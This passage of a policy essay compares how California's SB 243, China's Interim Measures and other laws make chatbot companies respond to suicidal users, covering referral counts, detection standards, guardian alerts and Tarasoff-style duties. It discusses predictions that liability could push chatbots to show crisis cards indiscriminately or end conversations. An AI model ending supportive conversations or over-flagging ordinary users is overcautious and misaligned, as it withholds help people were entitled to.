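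Suppose two companies each have a million users, of whom 1,500 are at risk. Both companies' detectors have a sensitivity of 98%, so each company shows a hotline card to 1,470 of these people. The detectors' specificity is 97% at Company A and 99.9% at Company B. If each flagged person sees one card, A issues 31,425 referrals and B issues 2,469.

Suppose 2% of the at-risk people who see A's card reach a counsellor (about 29 people). B's chatbot asks people what is putting them off and helps them with it, and 10% reach a counsellor (147 people). A would report almost 13 times as many referrals as B, although B got five times as many people to a counsellor.

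The count also depends on how often an app repeats a referral. Claude's card can reappear after a pause, while Gemini's crisis option stays available, so the same evening could produce several referrals on Claude and only one on Gemini. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, so his conversations alone could have added more than 100 referrals to the total without the company alerting anyone.

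Changes from year to year will be just as hard to interpret. A lower count could mean that fewer users were suicidal, that the app lost users, or that its detector got worse. The act doesn't require operators to report how many users they have, so readers can't calculate a rate.

The limit on the report's contents rightly stops companies from sending users' details to the state. The legislature could add to the report the total number of people who reached a counsellor without weakening that protection, because a total would identify nobody. Crisis lines could count these contacts by giving each chatbot company its own phone number or web link.

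### What "evidence-based" detection could mean

SB 243 also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but defines neither "evidence-based" nor "suicidal ideation". The requirement appears in the section on annual reports, so it is unclear whether it applies to the detector that triggers the referral or only to the figures a company sends to the state.

*Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, Hanson's analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, argues that companies will struggle to comply because they don't know what regulators will accept. It finds no scalable, highly accurate or universally validated way to predict an individual's intent to attempt suicide outside clinical settings. But SB 243 refers only to measuring suicidal thoughts, which is less ambitious than predicting intent.

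One plausible reading is that a company must use a validated questionnaire such as the Columbia scale. A chatbot could ask its questions, but the scale's validity depends on someone answering them, so it doesn't establish that software can infer the same answers from a conversation about another topic, such as rent. Hanson also considers brief surveys that people complete several times a day. These depend on honest answers, and participation varies between groups.

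Another reading is that the company must have tested its detector against clinicians' judgements, as Cerebral and Sona did. This is more practical, but a company could choose an easy test, such as one that, like Sona's, leaves out ambiguous conversations. Hanson describes research in which language models responded well to explicit statements but handled passive ideation inconsistently. One model treated a remark about wondering about death as a philosophical question and gave no crisis resources. A weak test would omit statements like the woman's wish not to wake up.

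A useful definition would require companies to measure both missed cases and false alarms in conversations from their own products, with passive ideation as a separate category. They would also have to search for missed cases, as the auditors of the Ash chatbot did. Clinicians would still disagree over who is at risk, but companies could publish the level of disagreement along with their results.

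Better detection also reduces privacy, since software that infers suicidal thoughts creates sensitive health information. Washington and Connecticut heavily restrict the use of inferred health data. Oregon's chatbot law extends detection to the "intent" to self-harm, which companies may have to infer from indirect signals. Hanson adds that removing identifying details from clinical conversations can also remove the context a detector needs to learn from, while keeping that context makes the writers easier to identify.

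These difficulties justify limits on how long companies keep the data and what else they use it for. They are a weaker argument against detection itself, because a company can show a card during a conversation without keeping a permanent record of the user's risk.

### How lawsuits could change what chatbots do

Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue the operator for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees and a court order to change the practice. The act doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a user wrote about suicide in 50 conversations and the chatbot never referred them to a crisis line, a court might count one violation or 50.

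An operator that showed the hotline card would have a good defence under this act even if nobody called. But the act leaves duties under other laws in place, so complying with it wouldn't by itself defeat negligence or product-liability claims like those in the suits against OpenAI.

Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* predicts that chatbots will respond to any hint of distress by showing the 988 number repeatedly or ending the conversation. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* warns that heavy-handed laws could stop users from disclosing distress and leave them worse off.

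The earlier formula for when to act shows why a company might overuse the card. Suppose a needless card costs the company one cent in annoyed users, while failing to show one to a person at risk costs an average of $10 in legal damages. The threshold is then 0.01/(0.01 + 10), or about 0.1%. That is below the 0.15% base rate for ChatGPT, so the cheapest policy would be to show everyone the card. If rarer lawsuits lower the average cost to $1, the threshold rises to about 1%, and the company has a reason to be more selective.

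The prediction that chatbots will end conversations is less convincing. SB 243 doesn't require them to, and Hanson notes that none of the recent state laws sets a threshold for ending a conversation. A cautious company might still decide that ending one is legally safer. California could make that less likely by stating that supportive conversation after a referral doesn't violate the act.

### Whom companies must contact in China

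China's Interim Measures took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, wrote them with four other government bodies. Chinese policy discussions had often cited the Character.AI case, and there were also reports of harm in China. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 和 汪, 2026), a critique by two legal scholars at Xiamen University, cites Chinese media reports that a chat app led a 10-year-old girl to injure herself.

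The measures cover services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide sustained emotional interaction. Customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools are exempt unless they offer such interaction. The woman's letter-writing assistant might therefore be exempt in China but covered in California. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the measures as unlikely to apply to providers outside China.

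The boundary is hard to draw because people can start to confide in an assistant. While the measures were still a draft, Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft Chinese technical standards, proposed three criteria: the system has emotion recognition switched on, the results affect its replies, and it uses a structured empathetic style. As Singer and Sheehan explain, a dialogue that met any two would count as emotional interaction. Under such a test, the rules could apply to the woman's conversation when it turned from her rent to her parents.

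Article 13 requires two levels of response, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa. If a user shows extreme emotional swings, the company must promptly produce calming content and encourage them to seek help. If the user is facing a serious financial loss or is clearly in a state that threatens their life or health, such as carrying out self-harm or suicide, the company must intervene and promptly contact their guardian or emergency contact.

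If the woman sent her message to a Chinese companion app, she would probably receive calming words and encouragement to seek help. The company would have to contact someone only if the danger became clear.

Lawyers at the firm Han Kun (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) write in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that companies must contact the guardian or emergency contact "when necessary", while the City-Yuwa translation and Latham & Watkins both describe contact as mandatory in these cases. If Han Kun's reading is right, a company could decide not to alert a parent who might be violent. The mandatory reading has no stated exception for an unsafe guardian.

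China has also addressed a limitation of ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, which users have to set up themselves. Under article 12, companies must require users to provide necessary information such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. This could cover the many people who would never look for such a setting, but some will give a false name or number, and a child who registers with an adult's identity could leave the company with the wrong person to call.

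The measures don't require the contact to accept the role in advance, so a former partner or a distant cousin could receive an alarming call without knowing that the user had named them. The measures also don't define "promptly" or require the company to check that the contact reached the user. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that Fan Kefeng, deputy director of China's electronics standards institute, has called for supporting standards, which could settle these details.

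董 and 汪 object that the special protections depend on age and overlook adults with mental illness. They want companies to assess users' vulnerability before offering highly immersive features. They say the contact's role is to support users rather than control access, but their proposed wording would require the contact's consent before a user with mental health problems could use a companionship service. That would give people with a diagnosis a strong reason to hide it.

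### Why human takeover disappeared

The more ambitious December 2025 draft, Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), would have required a person to take over the conversation when a user explicitly proposed to carry out suicide or self-harm. The company would also have had to contact a guardian or emergency contact, and to cover human takeovers in its safety assessments.

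City-Yuwa's translation of the final measures contains neither the takeover nor its assessment. The required assessment now covers how companies identify users in extreme states, respond to emergencies and manage interventions. Latham & Watkins and 段 et al. also describe the final crisis duties without mentioning a takeover.

Singer and Sheehan report that Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law, had objected to this part of the draft, arguing that another person suddenly appearing in a sensitive conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse. His objection is persuasive against an unannounced takeover but much weaker against a warm handoff that the user has agreed to. The draft didn't require the user's agreement, an introduction, or training in suicide prevention for the person taking over.

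Staffing human takeovers was another obstacle. Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026. If 0.15% of them needed one takeover a month and each lasted half an hour, the company would need about 1,600 full-time staff, before allowing for breaks or false alarms. The draft rule might not have applied to all of Doubao's conversations, but its definition was broad enough to worry companies because it covered "emotional interaction" without requiring it to be sustained.

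The regulator could have kept a requirement to offer users a trained person, while allowing them to refuse. Without it, the final measures rely on a relative or friend who may be asleep, frightened or contributing to the crisis. They also drop a more basic safeguard, the draft's requirement that companies tell people at high risk how to get professional help. The final text refers only to encouraging them to seek help and providing appropriate assistance. A company would be wise to include a crisis line, but the text doesn't explicitly require one.

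### Fines and withdrawn services in China

A company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. If the violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm, the fine is between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan, or about $15,000 to $30,000. These fines are small for a large technology company, and an order to suspend the service would harm it much more. App stores must also check that a companion app has completed its safety assessment.

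The largest platforms acted before any such order. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao announced the suspension of agent features. According to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, Yuanbao closed its user-built characters on 30 June, and Doubao and Qwen closed theirs around 15 July. Users had about ten days' notice before the July closures. Some mourned characters modelled on dead relatives, and others were angry at losing a companion they had talked to every day for two years.

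These closures could have put people at risk. The measures require companies to announce a shutdown in advance where possible, but not to identify distressed users or refer them to other support. Doubao directed its users to Maoxiang, a companion app with the same owner, so at least some of them had a replacement. Smaller apps kept running, and users who moved to them may have had weaker crisis support.

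### How the two laws compare

The table compares the crisis duties in the two laws.

| | California | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | The user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm | Extreme emotion for calming content; a clear threat to life for contacting someone |
| Who learns of the danger | Nobody besides the user and the company | A guardian or emergency contact |
| Consent | The user decides whether to contact the crisis service | The company collects the contact at sign-up and needs no fresh consent in a crisis |
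| Privacy | Reports to the state can't identify users | Companies can't share chats with others without consent or a legal basis |
| Penalty | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, through private suits | Fines of up to 200,000 yuan, suspension and removal from app stores |

Under the Chinese rules, notifying a guardian is in tension with protecting the user's privacy, which the privacy row doesn't show. A guardian who hears from the company will learn something very private even if the company sends no transcript. A short alert like OpenAI's would disclose less than a summary of the conversation, but the measures don't specify what the company should tell the contact.

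*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares China's draft with the California and New York laws and attributes the difference to how each country regards the user. It argues that American law leaves artificial relationships to individual choice and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and as part of a network of social relationships. This helps explain why the Chinese company has to call someone, while the American one shows the user a phone number.

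California's referral may do little for someone who believes they are a burden and will never call. China's contact rule could reach that person, but someone who is afraid of their family might then disclose nothing. A law could combine the advantages of both by requiring an immediate referral, an offer to connect the user to a trained counsellor, and, if the danger becomes clear, an alert to a contact the user has chosen.

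China's regulators may learn more about how interventions work. A company must submit a safety assessment to provincial authorities when it launches a service, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers the company's crisis response, so regulators could ask how many contacts answered and how many reached the user. But the measures don't require anyone to publish these assessments.

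### New York and the other state laws

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, before California's. It requires detection of suicidal risk, crisis referrals and repeated reminders that the user isn't talking to a human, according to William Fry's *China’s Draft Framework for Emotionally Interactive AI*. Hanson reports that by 2026 nearly a dozen states had passed laws requiring companion chatbots to detect suicidal users and connect them to crisis resources. Attorneys general usually enforce these laws.

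| State law | Provision relevant to handoff |
| --- | --- |
| New York, S3008C | Crisis referral, with reminders every three hours during sustained use |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | From January 2027, detection includes intent to self-harm; users can sue |
| Washington, HB 2225 | From January 2027, a protocol for suicide and self-harm; users can sue |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Companies must respond using "clinical best practices and expertise" |

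New Hampshire also allows private suits. Connecticut's standard seems stricter than a requirement to show a phone number, but clinicians would have to agree on what best practice means for a chatbot. In Congress, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bipartisan bill in 2025 to protect children from "predatory AI chatbots".

### The clinician's duty to protect

None of these American laws gives a chatbot company the duties of a therapist. The best-known of those duties comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. A student, Prosenjit Poddar, had told a psychologist at the university's health service that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they questioned him and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and Poddar killed her two months later.

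The court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim when they determine, or by the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else. This could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking another reasonable step. People often call this duty to protect a "duty to warn", although a warning is only one way to carry it out. The psychologist in the case had already told the police, which shows that a notification can fail to protect the victim.

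The duty depends on the special relationship between therapist and patient. American law doesn't generally require people to control someone else's conduct or rescue a stranger. The court made an exception because of this relationship and the therapist's professional training in judging danger. Other states later adopted the duty in different forms, some requiring clinicians to act and others only permitting it. California's legislature narrowed the duty to cases where a patient communicates a serious threat of violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

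*Tarasoff* is harder to apply to suicide because the patient and the potential victim are the same person. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), the parents of a young woman who had died by suicide argued that her psychiatrist should have warned them. A California appeal court declined to extend *Tarasoff* to suicide, citing the importance of confidentiality in therapy. It still recognised that a psychiatrist can be negligent by failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a patient's suicide, which might include closer monitoring or admission to hospital.

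In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no duty to refer people to professionals. The parents of a 24-year-old man had sued a church whose pastors counselled him before his suicide. The court found that the pastors did not have the kind of special relationship with him that a hospital has with a patient, and it worried that liability would discourage people from offering counselling. SB 243 now imposes a duty to refer on chatbot companies.

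By contrast, Maryland's highest court held in *Eisel v. Board of Education* (1991) that school counsellors must use reasonable means to try to prevent a student's suicide once they know of the student's intent. Counsellors had heard that a 13-year-old girl was talking about killing herself. They asked her about it, she denied it, and they didn't tell her parents. She later died in an apparent murder-suicide pact with another girl. The counsellors weren't treating her, but the school was responsible for her care during the day and could easily have called her father.

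### Whether chatbot companies should have a similar duty

The case for extending such a duty starts with what the company knows. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT things she hadn't told her therapist, and OpenAI's software allegedly flagged hundreds of Raine's messages. A company that designs a chatbot to encourage users to confide in it, monitors what they say and profits from the relationship has more control over the situation than a stranger who overhears a remark. When the company knows a user is a minor, its position also resembles that of the school in *Eisel*, because messaging a parent is a small burden and could prevent a death.

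The main argument against it is that a company doesn't have a clinician's relationship with its users. It hasn't agreed to treat them and often doesn't know their medical history. A therapist judges a few patients after talking to them, while a chatbot company would judge hundreds of millions of people, most of whom aren't at risk. Under a duty as strict as a therapist's, fear of being sued could lead the company to notify families or police on weak evidence. It would also have to monitor conversations closely enough to recognise the danger, even when users had never asked it to.

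There is also no accepted standard for what a careful company would do. *Tarasoff* holds therapists to the standard of their profession, but the psychiatrists studied by Vasan and colleagues disagreed about whether particular chatbot replies were safe. A court could ask whether the company followed its own protocol, but that test would favor companies whose protocols promise very little.

These objections are reasons not to treat a chatbot as a therapist, but they don't justify limiting the duty to a referral. A court can base a duty on the risk a product creates, without finding a professional relationship, as the judge did at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. That approach fits companion apps better than a comparison with therapy, because the company chooses how much its characters encourage users to become attached.

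A narrower legal duty could begin when flags were repeated or serious enough that a reasonable company would have a person review the conversation. If the reviewer found a serious danger, the company would have to offer the user a live connection to a counsellor and alert any contact the user had agreed to. If the company knew the user was a minor, it would normally also alert a parent or guardian, unless the conversation suggested that this would be dangerous.

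The duty would have to cover what the company should have noticed as well as what it knew. Otherwise, a company could avoid liability by switching off its detector or dismissing its reviewers. *Tarasoff* avoids this problem by also covering therapists who should have recognised the danger. For chatbots, legislators would first have to define a minimum standard of detection and review. SB 243 doesn't provide one, because it leaves the phrase "evidence-based methods" undefined.
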